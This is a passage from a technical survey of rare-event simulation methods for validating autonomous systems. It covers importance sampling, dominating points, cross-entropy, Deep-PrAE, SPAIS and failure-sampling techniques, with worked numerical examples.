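where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The third line completes the square, and the fourth recognises the integral as the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 8.

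Dividing by $P_{\text{fail}}^2$, which is $1.0 \times 10^{-9}$, gives about 5.5. Subtracting 1 gives the variance of a single run relative to the squared probability, so the relative error after $N$ runs is

$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{4.5}{N}},$$

and a relative error of 10% takes about 450 runs.

So few runs are enough for two reasons. First, about half the draws from the proposal fail, compared with one in 32,000 under the disturbance model. Second, the failing draws have an average weight of $6.3 \times 10^{-5}$ and a largest possible weight only about five times that, so no single run can dominate the estimate.

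A high share of failures would not be enough without moderate weights. The same calculation for a proposal centred at $m$ gives a second moment of $e^{m^2}\Phi(-(4+m))$, which leads to these costs:

| Centre of the proposal | Share of draws that fail | Runs for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (crude Monte Carlo) | 0.003% | 3.2 million |
| 2 | 2.3% | 5,300 |
| 4 | 50% | 450 |
| 6 | 97.7% | 3,200 |
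| 8 | 99.997% | 1.1 million |

With the centre at 8, nearly every run fails, yet the estimate is hardly better than crude Monte Carlo. About 99% of the failure probability lies between 4 and 5, but only 0.13% of the draws land there. A batch of 450 runs will often contain no such draw, and the estimate will then be much too low. Similarly, the AST policy that made the truck planner collide in 94.6% of runs isn't necessarily a good proposal, because it could be causing collisions with errors far larger than necessary.

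### The exponent and the factor in front

Large-deviation theory, the branch of probability that studies how fast rare events become rarer, explains why the most likely failure is such a good centre. Suppose all disturbances have standard deviation $\sigma$ instead of 1, and let $\sigma$ shrink. For a wide class of failure regions,

$$\lim_{\sigma \to 0}\; \sigma^2 \log P_{\text{fail}} = -\frac{d^2}{2},$$

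where $d$ is the distance from the origin to the nearest failure. In other words, the failure probability behaves like $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$ times a factor that changes much more slowly. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, prove a version of this for piecewise-linear models, which include many neural networks, as the output that counts as a failure gets more extreme.

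The most likely failure therefore determines the exponent but not the factor in front of it. Comparing System B with System C shows this. C fails everywhere outside the circle of radius 4, so its nearest failure is at distance 4, like B's.

| Standard deviation $\sigma$ | $P_{\text{fail}}$ of B | $P_{\text{fail}}$ of C | C divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | 11 |
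| 0.5 | $6.2 \times 10^{-16}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-14}$ | 20 |
| 0.25 | $6.4 \times 10^{-58}$ | $2.6 \times 10^{-56}$ | 40 |

For C, $-\sigma^2 \log P_{\text{fail}}$ is exactly 8 in every row. For B it falls from 10.4 to 8.8 and then 8.2, approaching the same limit. Yet the ratio between the two failure probabilities doubles each time the noise halves, so one system can fail 40 times as often as the other even as these values converge.

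As an estimate of the failure probability, $e^{-8}$ is right for C, 11 times too high for B and 300 times too high for System A, the small disc. Simulations around the most likely failure estimate the factor needed to correct it. For A, a proposal centred at $(4, 0)$ hits the disc in only about 0.5% of draws, but reaching a 10% error takes about 21,000 runs instead of 88 million.

### Turning a trajectory into a proposal

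A simulated run has many disturbances instead of one. Suppose tree search has returned a failing trajectory $x_1^*, \ldots, x_T^*$, and under the disturbance model each $x_t$ is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma_t$. The tester moves the mean at each time step to $x_t^*$. A new run then has the weight

$$\frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{q(\mathbf{x})} = \exp\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{(x_t^*)^2 - 2\,x_t^*\,x_t}{2\sigma_t^2}\right).$$

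The trajectory's distance from the origin, in standard deviations, is $\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t^*/\sigma_t)^2}$. A trajectory of 64 steps, each with a disturbance of half a standard deviation, has a distance of 4, although none of its disturbances would look unusual alone. If this trajectory is the most likely failure and the failures fill the half-space beyond it, estimating their probability again takes about 450 runs. The number of time steps doesn't affect this number, because the weight depends only on how far a run moves in the direction of the trajectory.

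A trajectory from a real search is rarely so convenient, and the tester has several things to do before trusting the estimate:

1. **Remove disturbances that did not matter.** Shifting the mean by $u$ standard deviations in a direction that has no effect on the outcome multiplies the second moment by $e^{u^2}$. Tree search over random seeds draws every disturbance at random, including the irrelevant ones. With 99 irrelevant disturbances of ordinary size, the factor is about $e^{99}$, or $10^{43}$, and nearly all the weights are so small that the estimate comes out far too low. One simple remedy is to move each disturbance back towards its mean for as long as the run still fails.
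2. **Shift the means.** The tester centres the proposal on the cleaned trajectory. This takes more access than Lee and colleagues' tree search did, because the tester has to set the distribution of each disturbance instead of choosing a seed.
3. **Widen the spread a little.** A wider proposal is more likely to reach failures away from the centre. For System B, doubling the standard deviation raises the cost from 450 runs to about 990. In many dimensions, widening is much more expensive. With 100 irrelevant disturbances, a standard deviation 10% larger multiplies the second moment by 4.6, and a doubled one multiplies it by about $10^{18}$.
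4. **Keep a share of the original distribution.** The tester might draw 90% of runs from the shifted proposal and 10% from the disturbance model. No weight can then exceed 10, because the mixture's density is never less than a tenth of $p(\mathbf{x})$. For System B, this raises the cost only to about 510 runs.
5. **Refine with the cross-entropy method.** The tester refits the proposal to the failing runs and their weights, then draws again. The early rounds with temporary thresholds are usually unnecessary, because many draws from the shifted proposal already fail.
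6. **Estimate from new runs.** The final estimate uses only draws from the final proposal.

The first step matters in practice because the collisions that AST found in the truck study included sensor errors that did not contribute to the crash. A proposal centred on such a sequence would include those errors too, even though they make the sequence less likely.

The fifth step can produce a bad proposal if the tester lets it choose the spread. Under the disturbance model, the failures of System B have a mean of 4.23 and a standard deviation of 0.22, so the cross-entropy method would converge towards a narrow bell curve with those values. With that proposal, the estimate's second moment is infinite. For System B, this happens whenever the proposal's variance is less than half that of the disturbance model, because far from the centre the squared weights then grow faster than the proposal's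 density falls. The tester can avoid the problem by fixing the spread and updating only the mean, or by mixing in a share of the original distribution, as in step 4.

The shifted means are also set in advance for each time step. If a pilot's random turn early in an encounter puts the aircraft on a different path, the later shifts may no longer push it towards a collision. One way to deal with this is to use proposals that depend on the current state.

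### A second region that the search missed

The more serious problem is a failure that the search never found. Let the system fail when $x \ge 4$ and also when $x \le -4.2$. The nearest failure is still at 4, so a perfect search returns the same answer as before. The failure probability, however, has risen to

$$\Phi(-4) + \Phi(-4.2) \approx 3.2 \times 10^{-5} + 1.3 \times 10^{-5} = 4.5 \times 10^{-5}.$$

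A proposal centred at 4 produces a value below −4.2 with probability $\Phi(-8.2)$, about once in $8 \times 10^{15}$ draws. After 450 runs, the tester will report roughly $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ with an apparent error of 10%. The true value is 42% higher, well outside the usual 95% interval. More runs make the result more misleading, because 45,000 of them would give the same wrong answer with an apparent error of 1%.

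The estimator is still unbiased, as importance sampling guarantees. On the extremely rare occasion that a draw reaches −4.2, its weight is $e^{24.8}$, or about 59 billion, which makes up for all the batches that missed. These weights add

$$\int_{-\infty}^{-4.2} p(x)\,w(x)\,dx = e^{16}\,\Phi(-0.2) \approx 3.7 \times 10^6$$

to the second moment, which was $5.5 \times 10^{-9}$ before. The variance per run is about 80 billion times that of crude Monte Carlo. The tester can't see this in the results, because the sample variance comes from the same draws that missed the second region.

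Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove that this normally happens. They consider failures above $\gamma$ or below $-k\gamma$, with $k$ between 0 and 3 and a proposal centred at $\gamma$. The example here has $\gamma = 4$ and $k = 1.05$. As $\gamma$ grows, the true relative variance grows exponentially. But if the number of runs grows only polynomially, the estimate settles near the probability of the region above $\gamma$ alone, and the apparent error stays small.

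Glasserman and Wang (1997) had already given the general warning in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, where they constructed cases in which the proposal derived from large-deviation theory performs provably badly. In some of them, the variance falls more slowly than a naive estimator's as the event becomes rarer. In the two-region example, the variance rises, because halving the noise replaces $e^{16}$ with $e^{64}$.

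If the tester knows about both regions, the remedy is simple. Half the draws come from a normal distribution centred at 4 and half from one centred at −4.2. The density of this mixture is at least half that of each component, so the second moment is at most

$$2\,e^{16}\,\Phi(-8) + 2\,e^{17.64}\,\Phi(-8.4) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-8}.$$

Dividing by the squared failure probability and subtracting 1 leaves about 5.5, so a 10% error takes at most about 550 runs. The precautions from the previous list do much less:

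| Proposal | Draws in the second region | Runs for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance model (crude Monte Carlo) | 1 in 75,000 | 2.2 million |
| Centred at 4 | 1 in $8 \times 10^{15}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Centred at 4, standard deviation doubled | 1 in 48,000 | 580,000 |
| 90% centred at 4, 10% disturbance model | 1 in 750,000 | 6.6 million |
| Half centred at 4, half at −4.2 | 1 in 4 | 550 |

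Keeping 10% of the original distribution prevents the extremely large variance, but the tester then samples the second region only a tenth as often as with crude Monte Carlo. A batch of 500 runs will almost certainly miss that region, and its results will look as convincing as before. Widening the spread has the same limitation. Both precautions help only a tester who can do hundreds of thousands of runs.

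*Efficient Importance Sampling for Monte Carlo Evaluation of Exceedance Probabilities* (Chan and Lai, 2007) also responds to Glasserman and Wang's counterexamples with mixtures. The components are *exponentially twisted* distributions, which are shifted normals when the disturbances are normal. Chan and Lai prove that certain mixtures of this kind are asymptotically optimal, so the number of samples needed for a given relative error grows far more slowly than the probability shrinks. Such a proof assumes the right mixture, so with a black-box simulator the tester still has to find every region that belongs in it.

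### Finding every centre

How many centres does a system need? The weight formula gives the answer. With independent standard normal disturbances and a proposal centred at a failure $\mathbf{a}$, the weight of a run is

$$w(\mathbf{x}) = e^{-|\mathbf{a}|^2/2}\; e^{-\mathbf{a} \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{a})}.$$

The weight is at most $e^{-|\mathbf{a}|^2/2}$ at every point beyond the plane through $\mathbf{a}$ perpendicular to the line from the origin, because $\mathbf{a} \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{a})$ is positive there. On the near side of the plane, the weight can grow without limit. One centre is therefore enough if all the failures lie beyond its plane, as they do whenever the failure region is convex. Systems A and B meet this condition. In the two-region example, the failures below −4.2 are on the near side of the plane at 4.

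When one plane isn't enough, the tester needs a set of *dominating points*. Every failure must lie beyond the plane of at least one of them, each must be the most likely failure beyond its own plane, and none can be superfluous. Bai and colleagues find them one at a time:

1. Find the most likely failure.
2. Discard everything beyond its plane.
3. Find the most likely failure in what remains, and repeat until no failures are left.
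4. Draw from a mixture with one shifted normal distribution, in equal shares, for each point found.

This procedure finds all the dominating points only if each search is exact. The group made the searches exact by using the system's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box. They studied random forests and neural networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. These models are piecewise linear, so the search for the most likely failure becomes a *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each ReLU unit, a variable set to 0 or 1 records whether the unit passes its input on. A solver can then prove that no other failure is more likely than the one it found, which tree search can't do.

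Bai's group first tried the method on two-dimensional toy problems. In one, the failure region of a trained network had two separate parts, and the method found one point in each, about 4.2 and 5.5 from the origin. They then trained a forest of ten trees and a network with two hidden layers of 20 units on data from a gamma-ray telescope, to tell gamma rays from background cosmic rays using ten features of an image. They added Gaussian noise to the features of an image that both models classified correctly, and estimated the probability that the classification changed.

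The forest had 53 dominating points and the network had 217. With 50,000 draws per estimate, the confidence intervals were tight at every noise level tested. Even for these small models with ten inputs, a proposal centred only on the most likely failure would have left out 216 of the network's 217 points. However, the proven bound on the second moment grows in proportion to the number of centres.

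### Deep-PrAE: an upper bound for a black box

Arief and colleagues extend the method to simulators whose internals are unknown. Their procedure, Deep-PrAE, first collects simulated runs, some of which fail, and trains a neural network to predict from the disturbances whether a run fails. It then finds the dominating points of the region where the network predicts failure, which is possible because the network's internals are known, and draws samples from the mixture.

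The network will be wrong in places, and missing part of the failure region would again make the estimate too low. Deep-PrAE therefore enlarges the predicted failure region until it is certain to contain the real one. This guarantee assumes *orthogonal monotonicity*, which means that if a set of disturbances causes a failure, making any of them more extreme also causes a failure. Equivalently, if a run is safe, so is every run with milder disturbances in the same directions. Each safe run therefore identifies a box of safe disturbances, and the procedure treats everything outside these boxes as a possible failure. This gives an upper bound on the failure probability, which is usually what a regulator needs.

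The group tested the procedure on four problems:

- **Two failure regions in two dimensions.** In one setting the true probability was $4.1 \times 10^{-24}$. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found one of the two dominating points. Its estimates were consistently about 50% too low, with a small apparent error. With two normal distributions, it did well. Deep-PrAE trained on the samples from the poor version and still gave a valid upper bound.
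- **Everything outside a ball in five dimensions.** This is System C with more disturbances, and it has infinitely many dominating points. For a true probability of about $1.2 \times 10^{-8}$, the cross-entropy method gave estimates that were too low even with 75 normal distributions, again with a small apparent error. Deep-PrAE used between 49 and 153 centres, depending on the size of its network, and gave valid upper bounds.
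- **A random walk of ten steps.** A failure occurs if the walk ever rises above a given level. The upper bounds were at most 2.5 times the true probability.
- **A car following another on a road.** The car behind uses the Intelligent Driver Model, the same textbook formula that failed so often in the truck study. The driver in front changes acceleration at random every four seconds for a minute, which makes 15 Gaussian disturbances.

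In the car-following test, crude Monte Carlo produced no crash in 10,000 runs at any setting. Deep-PrAE needed 42 centres in the setting with the weakest brakes. A simpler version that used the boxes without a neural network to smooth their jagged outline needed 5,644. Arief and colleagues report that checking whether the crash probability is below $10^{-8}$ would take Deep-PrAE 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for crude Monte Carlo.

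Nobody knows the true crash probability in this example, so the evidence that other methods underestimated it is indirect. The cross-entropy method gave a lower estimate with one normal distribution than with 64, probably because it missed some failure regions. The monotonicity assumption is also uncertain. The group's plots of crashes for pairs of disturbances are consistent with it, but such plots cannot rule out an exception elsewhere in the 15 dimensions.

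Other systems clearly violate the assumption. Some ACAS X failures depend on two aircraft crossing in altitude within a few seconds, and a larger disturbance would have moved the crossing and prevented the failure. In such a system, the "cleared" boxes may contain failures, so the upper bound is no longer guaranteed. Arief and colleagues suggest learning a transformation of the disturbances under which the failures become monotone, but leave this for future work.

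### When a missed region does no harm

Requiring every dominating point can also be too strict. If the second region in the example moves from −4.2 to −11, its probability falls to $1.9 \times 10^{-28}$, and leaving it out changes the total by less than one part in $10^{23}$. But the region still adds $e^{16}\,\Phi(-7)$, or $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, to the second moment of a proposal centred at 4. By the variance formula, a 10% error now takes 1.1 million runs instead of 450.

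In practice, 450 runs give an excellent estimate. The variance is large only because of draws that would occur about once in $10^{50}$ runs. The same four researchers who devised the search for all dominating points make this argument in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021). They propose judging an estimator by how likely it is to come close to the true value with a realistic number of runs. They call this standard *probabilistic efficiency* and prove that the most significant dominating points are enough to meet it. If there is only one such point, the tester needs no mixture.

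The proof concerns the limit as failures become ever rarer, where a less likely region becomes negligible compared with the most likely one. In the original example, the region below −4.2 accounts for 30% of the failure probability. Its share falls to 3.5% if the noise halves, and to about two in a million if the noise halves again. But testers have to work with the noise that the real system faces, and at the original level, leaving out that region makes the estimate 30% too low.

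Under either the strict rule or the lenient one, therefore, a tester cannot tell from a batch of runs centred at 4 whether a missed region is at −11, where it is harmless, or at −4.2, where it is not. The 2021 paper offers probabilistic efficiency as a complement to the older criteria for problems where finding every dominating point takes too much computation, but calls the older criteria safer when finding them all is feasible. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, use large-deviation theory to study how estimators behave when the proposal is not necessarily optimal, which is the normal situation when starting from a search result.

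A tester with a black-box simulator can at least search repeatedly from different starting points, penalising each search for returning to a failure already found. If the later searches find new failure regions, the mixture needs more centres. If they find none, the tester has some evidence that the mixture is complete, though no formula turns this into a confidence level.

### An estimator's tool used for falsification

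The cross-entropy method can also be used to search for failures, as in the flight planner study. *Falsification of temporal properties of hybrid systems using the cross-entropy method* (Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos, 2012) uses it to look for violations of temporal-logic requirements in systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, like the car transmission. Uniformly random inputs are often poor at exposing rare violations, and a better input distribution is hard to choose by hand. The cross-entropy method learns one from the simulations, and the paper presents several families of distributions it can select from.

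For falsification, robustness can serve as the score that selects inputs in each round. For the transmission's speed requirement, the distribution would move towards high throttle and low brake. The search can stop at the first input with negative robustness, but an estimator has to continue until it has found enough failures for a precise estimate.

A falsifier can also omit the weights, which keep an estimator's proposal close to the failure distribution. Without them, the method moves towards the inputs that violate the requirement most, however improbable they are. In the table of proposals for System B, its proposal could easily end up at 8 instead of 4.

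In the same year, Jegourel, Legay and Sedwards (2012), in *Cross entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking*, applied the method to its original task. They used cross-entropy to tune the proposal so that they could estimate the probability of a rare property of a random system in a reasonable time.

A cross-entropy search produces a distribution with a known density. If a tester later obtains a disturbance model, they can estimate the failure probability by drawing new runs from that distribution and weighting the failures. The estimate will be good only if the distribution covers the likely failures as well as the severe ones, so a tester who plans to do this should include the weights in the search from the start.

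## Control tasks with many time steps: sampling failures by their likelihood

An inverted pendulum is a pole that a controller keeps upright while random pushes disturb it. It can fall left or right. A search for the most likely failure returns one fall, and a proposal centred on that fall may miss every fall to the other side. Several research groups therefore work on a task between search and estimation, which is to draw many failures from the failure distribution so that each kind appears as often as it would among failures in operation.

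Such a sample shows how much each kind of failure contributes to the risk. In the earlier example of a system that fails above 4 and below −4.2, about 300 of 1,000 draws from the failure distribution would lie below −4.2, so repairing only the upper region would leave about 30% of the risk. An engineer can also use the draws to train a proposal distribution for importance sampling, since the failure distribution is the ideal proposal.

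Failures alone, however many there are, aren't enough to estimate how often the system fails. If a tester adds harmless traffic to a driving simulation until collisions are half as common, the same collisions still occur in the same proportions to each other. Estimating the failure probability takes an additional step, which some of these methods leave out.

### Why long runs need a proposal that reacts

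A proposal built from a stress test has shifts fixed in advance for each time step, so in a run with many steps the shifts may come too early or too late.

Suppose a run has 200 steps and the system is vulnerable at only one of them. The starting conditions determine which one, all 200 are equally likely, and the simulator's state shows when the moment has come. The run fails if the disturbance at that step, a standard normal variable, is at least 4. The failure probability is again $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$. A tester has several options:

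- **Shift the one step where the search found its failure.** The shift comes at the right moment in one run out of 200, and a typical batch gives an estimate about 200 times too low, or zero.
- **Shift every step by 4.** Each of the 199 irrelevant shifts multiplies the second moment by $e^{16}$, which makes the estimate worthless.
- **Mix 200 proposals that each shift a different step.** This works, but a 10% error can take up to about 110,000 runs.
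- **Look at the state and shift only the vulnerable step.** This takes about 450 runs, as if the other 199 steps did not exist.

*Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2025) describes this difficulty in an earlier framework that used reinforcement learning to find paths to failure and then centred a proposal distribution on them. The variance grew with the number of disturbances and time steps, and in the worst case the estimated probability could exceed 1.

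### The exact reactive proposal

Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, derived the best possible reactive proposal. Let $v(s)$ be the probability that a run now in state $s$ will end in failure, and let $s'$ be the state that follows disturbance $x$. If the current state and the disturbance fully determine the next state, the proposal is

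$$\pi(x \mid s) = p(x \mid s)\,\frac{v(s')}{v(s)}.$$

It makes a disturbance more likely in proportion to how much that disturbance raises the chance of failure. Over a whole failing run, the weight is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(x_t \mid s_{t-1})}{\pi(x_t \mid s_{t-1})} = \frac{v(s_0)}{v(s_1)} \cdot \frac{v(s_1)}{v(s_2)} \cdots \frac{v(s_{T-1})}{v(s_T)} = v(s_0),$$

because neighbouring terms cancel and $v(s_T) = 1$ at a failure. Every run fails, and every weight equals the failure probability from the starting state.

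A simple example is a pole that moves one notch left or right at random, 20 times, and fails if it ends at least 18 notches from upright. Of the $2^{20}$ possible sequences, 42 fail, so the failure probability is $4.0 \times 10^{-5}$. The exact proposal is equally likely to move left or right at first. After one notch to the right, it moves right again with probability 19/21. After two notches to the right, that probability is 18/19. Half of its runs fall to the left and half to the right. A fixed proposal that moves right 95% of the time would almost never produce a fall to the left, so its estimate would normally be about half the true value.

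To use the formula, the tester must already know the failure probability from every state. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer approximated it with dynamic programming, which starts at the failures and works backwards. They tested a simulated self-driving car that turns left onto a main road, where another driver may speed up, slow down or signal misleadingly. Collisions occurred in 0.8% of crude Monte Carlo runs and 16.7% of runs from the new proposal. An exact proposal would cause a collision in every run whose starting position made one possible, so either the approximation was coarse or many starting positions could not lead to a collision.

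The number of states limits this approach. Each car has 900 possible states, so two cars have 810,000 combinations and five cars have about $6 \times 10^{14}$. For five cars, the group solved each pair separately and trained a neural network to combine the answers. The collision rate was 22.2%, compared with 0.11% with crude Monte Carlo. In one collision, a driver signalled a turn but continued straight, and the self-driving car pulled out too early. The group left a precise estimate of the collision probability to future work.

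In his thesis *Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, Corso (2021) presents state-dependent sampling as a key contribution. He reports that it is more efficient than ordinary importance sampling, but that the size of the state space may limit it.

### Learning the proposal with a neural network

A neural network can replace the table of states. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained one with PG-AIS, a method that resembles reinforcement learning. PG-AIS weights each run as a whole when it calculates a training step. The weight of a long run is a product of many ratios, so a few runs can dominate the training.

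Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, address this problem with a method called SPAIS. At each time step, two small networks read the state and output the mean and covariance of a normal distribution $q_\theta(x \mid s)$, from which the next disturbance comes. The weight of a complete run $\tau$ is

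$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(x_t \mid s_t)}{q_\theta(x_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The rest of the simulation, including the choice of starting state, has the same density under both distributions, so it cancels. One normal distribution per state is enough for the pendulum's two directions of failure, because the proposal can push a left-leaning pole further left and a right-leaning pole further right.

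**A target that includes near misses.** Ordinary failure sampling gives every safe run a density of zero, so an untrained proposal has nothing to learn from. SPAIS replaces the yes-or-no test for failure with a smooth curve. If $g(\tau)$ is a score that reaches a threshold $\gamma$ at failure, the relaxed target is

$$\tilde p(\tau) \propto \frac{p(\tau)}{1 + e^{-(g(\tau) - \gamma)/\beta}}.$$

The experiments used $\beta = 0.01$. A run that falls short of the threshold by 0.05 then keeps about 0.7% of its density. Runs that fall short by 0.4 and 0.5 keep almost none, but the closer run keeps about 22,000 times as much as the other, which is enough to guide training toward the threshold.

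SPAIS minimises the *forward* Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\tilde p/q_\theta)$ over runs drawn from the target, which heavily penalises a proposal that misses failures. Suppose half of the failures are falls to the left and half are falls to the right. A proposal that matches the rightward falls perfectly but produces a leftward fall only once in $10^{15}$ draws has a divergence of about 16.6 from the failure distribution. A proposal that covers both sides in the right proportions but uses half its runs on safe trajectories has a divergence of only 0.69. The reverse divergence, which averages over runs from the proposal, would be 0.69 for the first proposal and infinite for the second.

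**Training runs from a Markov chain.** The forward divergence requires draws from the target, which nobody has at the start. SPAIS keeps a set of $N$ training runs and gradually moves it towards the target:

1. Draw $N$ new runs from the current proposal, and store their scores and weights for the final estimate.
2. Compare each new run $\tau'$ with one run $\tau$ in the training set. Replace the old run with probability $\min(1, \tilde w(\tau')/\tilde w(\tau))$, where $\tilde w$ is the relaxed target density divided by the proposal density.
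3. Adjust the networks so that the disturbances in the training set become more likely, and repeat.

Every run in the training set counts equally, so no single weight can dominate a training step. A failure that the proposal rarely produces has a high $\tilde w$, so new runs seldom replace it, and it continues to shift the proposal towards similar failures. But a kind of failure that no run has reached has no influence on the proposal, so SPAIS can miss failures, as the cross-entropy method can.

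The final estimate uses the exact definition of failure, so the relaxed target does not bias it. It also includes the training runs, each weighted by the proposal that produced it, which is valid but can add noise. The first proposal imitates the disturbance model, so an early failure has a weight of about 1. In an experiment with 50,000 runs, one such failure adds $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to the estimate.

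### Results on four systems

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer tested SPAIS on an inverted pendulum with random pushes, a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk, an aircraft collision avoidance system, and the F-16's automatic system for avoiding the ground. The disturbances affect the pedestrian's acceleration and the car's perception of the pedestrian in the crosswalk test, and the other aircraft's vertical speed in the collision avoidance test. The F-16 starts at 578 feet, pitched down 27 degrees, with errors in its measured orientation and rotation.

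The group obtained reference probabilities from 10 million crude Monte Carlo runs per system:

| System | Time steps | Disturbances per step | Reference probability | Failures in reference runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 1 | $1.96 \times 10^{-5}$ | 196 |
| Crosswalk | 100 | 5 | $5.90 \times 10^{-5}$ | 590 |
| Collision avoidance | 40 | 1 | $2.23 \times 10^{-5}$ | 223 |
| F-16 | 200 | 6 | $6.59 \times 10^{-5}$ | 659 |

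Each method then had 50,000 runs in each of ten trials. The cross-entropy baseline used a proposal that ignores the state. Each cell below gives the average signed error with its spread across trials, then the average absolute error, all as percentages of the reference probability.

| System | Crude Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | PG-AIS | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −39 ± 99; 81 | −54 ± 5; 53 | −41 ± 28; 47 | −4 ± 6; 6 |
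| Crosswalk | 15 ± 36; 28 | −22 ± 11; 22 | −26 ± 55; 41 | −2 ± 13; 9 |
| Collision avoidance | 30 ± 55; 54 | −18 ± 50; 26 | −91 ± 10; 91 | −5 ± 27; 18 |
| F-16 | 39 ± 88; 74 | 63 ± 175; 113 | −91 ± 45; 94 | 6 ± 10; 9 |

SPAIS had the smallest average error on every system, by both measures. If the spreads are standard deviations, crude Monte Carlo would need about 14 million runs to be as consistent as SPAIS on the pendulum, 1.5 million on the F-16, 1 million on the crosswalk and 600,000 on collision avoidance. These figures are rough because they are based on only ten trials.

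On the pendulum, the cross-entropy method missed a failure region. Its proposal pushed the pole in only one direction, and its estimates were consistently about half the true value. They varied slightly less across trials than those of SPAIS, so a tester without the reference value would have had no reason to distrust them.

Collision avoidance was the hardest system for SPAIS, with an average error of 18%, compared with 26% for cross-entropy. The paper claims that SPAIS at least halves the variance of the baselines, but it measures variance by absolute error, and here cross-entropy's error was only 1.4 times as large. A possible reason is that SPAIS draws the other aircraft's starting position from the unmodified encounter model. If only a few positions are dangerous, many runs start where no disturbances can cause a collision.

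The reference values have errors too. The pendulum's reference is based on 196 failures, which gives it a relative error of about 7%, so the experiment can't show whether SPAIS's true error is below the measured 6%. All four probabilities had to be high enough for crude Monte Carlo to measure, so the results don't show how the method performs on failures a thousand times rarer.

In the F-16 runs, the learned proposal increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the aircraft began to pull up, which delayed the manoeuvre. A fixed list of errors could do this only if the pull-up always began at nearly the same time.

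### Methods that return only failures

Markov chains can also sample failures directly. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient of the density to make large but plausible changes to a trajectory. Like SPAIS, the method assigns some density to near misses. It needs a simulator that supplies gradients, so it can't be used on compiled software such as ACAS X. On a pendulum with a neural network controller, 98% of its samples were failures, compared with 0.3% for crude Monte Carlo.

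Falls in one direction had an average log density of −17.4, compared with −28.1 for falls in the other, and the paper suggests that the controller may be more robust in the second direction. But these averages don't measure how much each direction contributes to the risk, especially since the runs varied in length. The share of samples in each direction would measure this, but only if the chains move freely between the two. The group ran ten separate chains because a single chain may stay where it started, so the shares may partly depend on the starting points.

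Diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic samples, need no gradients from the simulator. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) introduced DiFS, which Warner's group later used on the truck planner. DiFS trains a diffusion model to generate disturbances that lead to a specified level of robustness. It repeatedly lowers that level, simulates the generated disturbances and retrains on the runs closest to failure.

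To check the samples, the group collected 1,000 real failures of a simulated lunar lander by crude Monte Carlo, which took 2 billion runs and the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. *Coverage* is the share of these real failures that have at least one generated sample nearby. AST's runs failed 91% of the time but covered only 3% of the real failures, while DiFS's runs failed 67% of the time and covered 88%. On a version of the F-16 problem, coverage was 0.2% for AST and 98% for DiFS.

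High coverage doesn't guarantee the right proportions, because a real failure counts as covered if just one sample is near it. DiFS also trains on its own earlier samples without weighting them, so its training doesn't directly correct wrong proportions. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to generate failures from any initial traffic state at a four-way intersection. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) uses sampling to find likely and severe failures and then repair the system. These methods also generate failures without estimating the failure probability.

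### Methods that also return a probability

Lipkis and Agogino, at NASA, start a Markov chain at the failure that AST has found, which avoids a long search for the first one. The chain proposes a change to the disturbances and accepts it only if the run still fails, with a probability that depends on how likely the new disturbances are. To get a failure probability, they build a series of distributions between the disturbance model and the failure distribution:

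$$q_\lambda(\mathbf{x}) = p(\mathbf{x})\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\beta\, d(\mathbf{x})}{\ln \lambda}\right), \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1,$$

where $d(\mathbf{x})$ is the closest that the run comes to failure and $\beta$ sets the scale. When $\lambda$ is near 0, the exponential is close to 1 and safe runs keep their density. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, only failures keep theirs. The total mass therefore falls from 1 to $P_{\text{fail}}$. A technique called *path sampling* measures how fast its logarithm changes at many values of $\lambda$ and combines the results:

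$$\ln P_{\text{fail}} = -\int_0^1 \frac{\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{q_\lambda}[d(\mathbf{x})]}{\lambda\,(\ln \lambda)^2}\, d\lambda.$$

The method works with logarithms, which suits very small probabilities. Lipkis and Agogino tested it on two simple problems and found a small upward bias that shrank with more samples. Their published algorithm changes every disturbance at once by a full draw from the disturbance model, so it would need smaller steps for long runs. With 200 standard normal disturbances, a chain would accept only about one such change in 40 billion, even if every candidate led to a failure.

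*Affine Invariant Langevin Dynamics for rare-event sampling* (2026) draws samples from a smoothed density that is highest near failures. One of its two estimators multiplies the share of samples that fail by an estimate of the total mass under the smoothed density. The other uses the samples to build a proposal for importance sampling.

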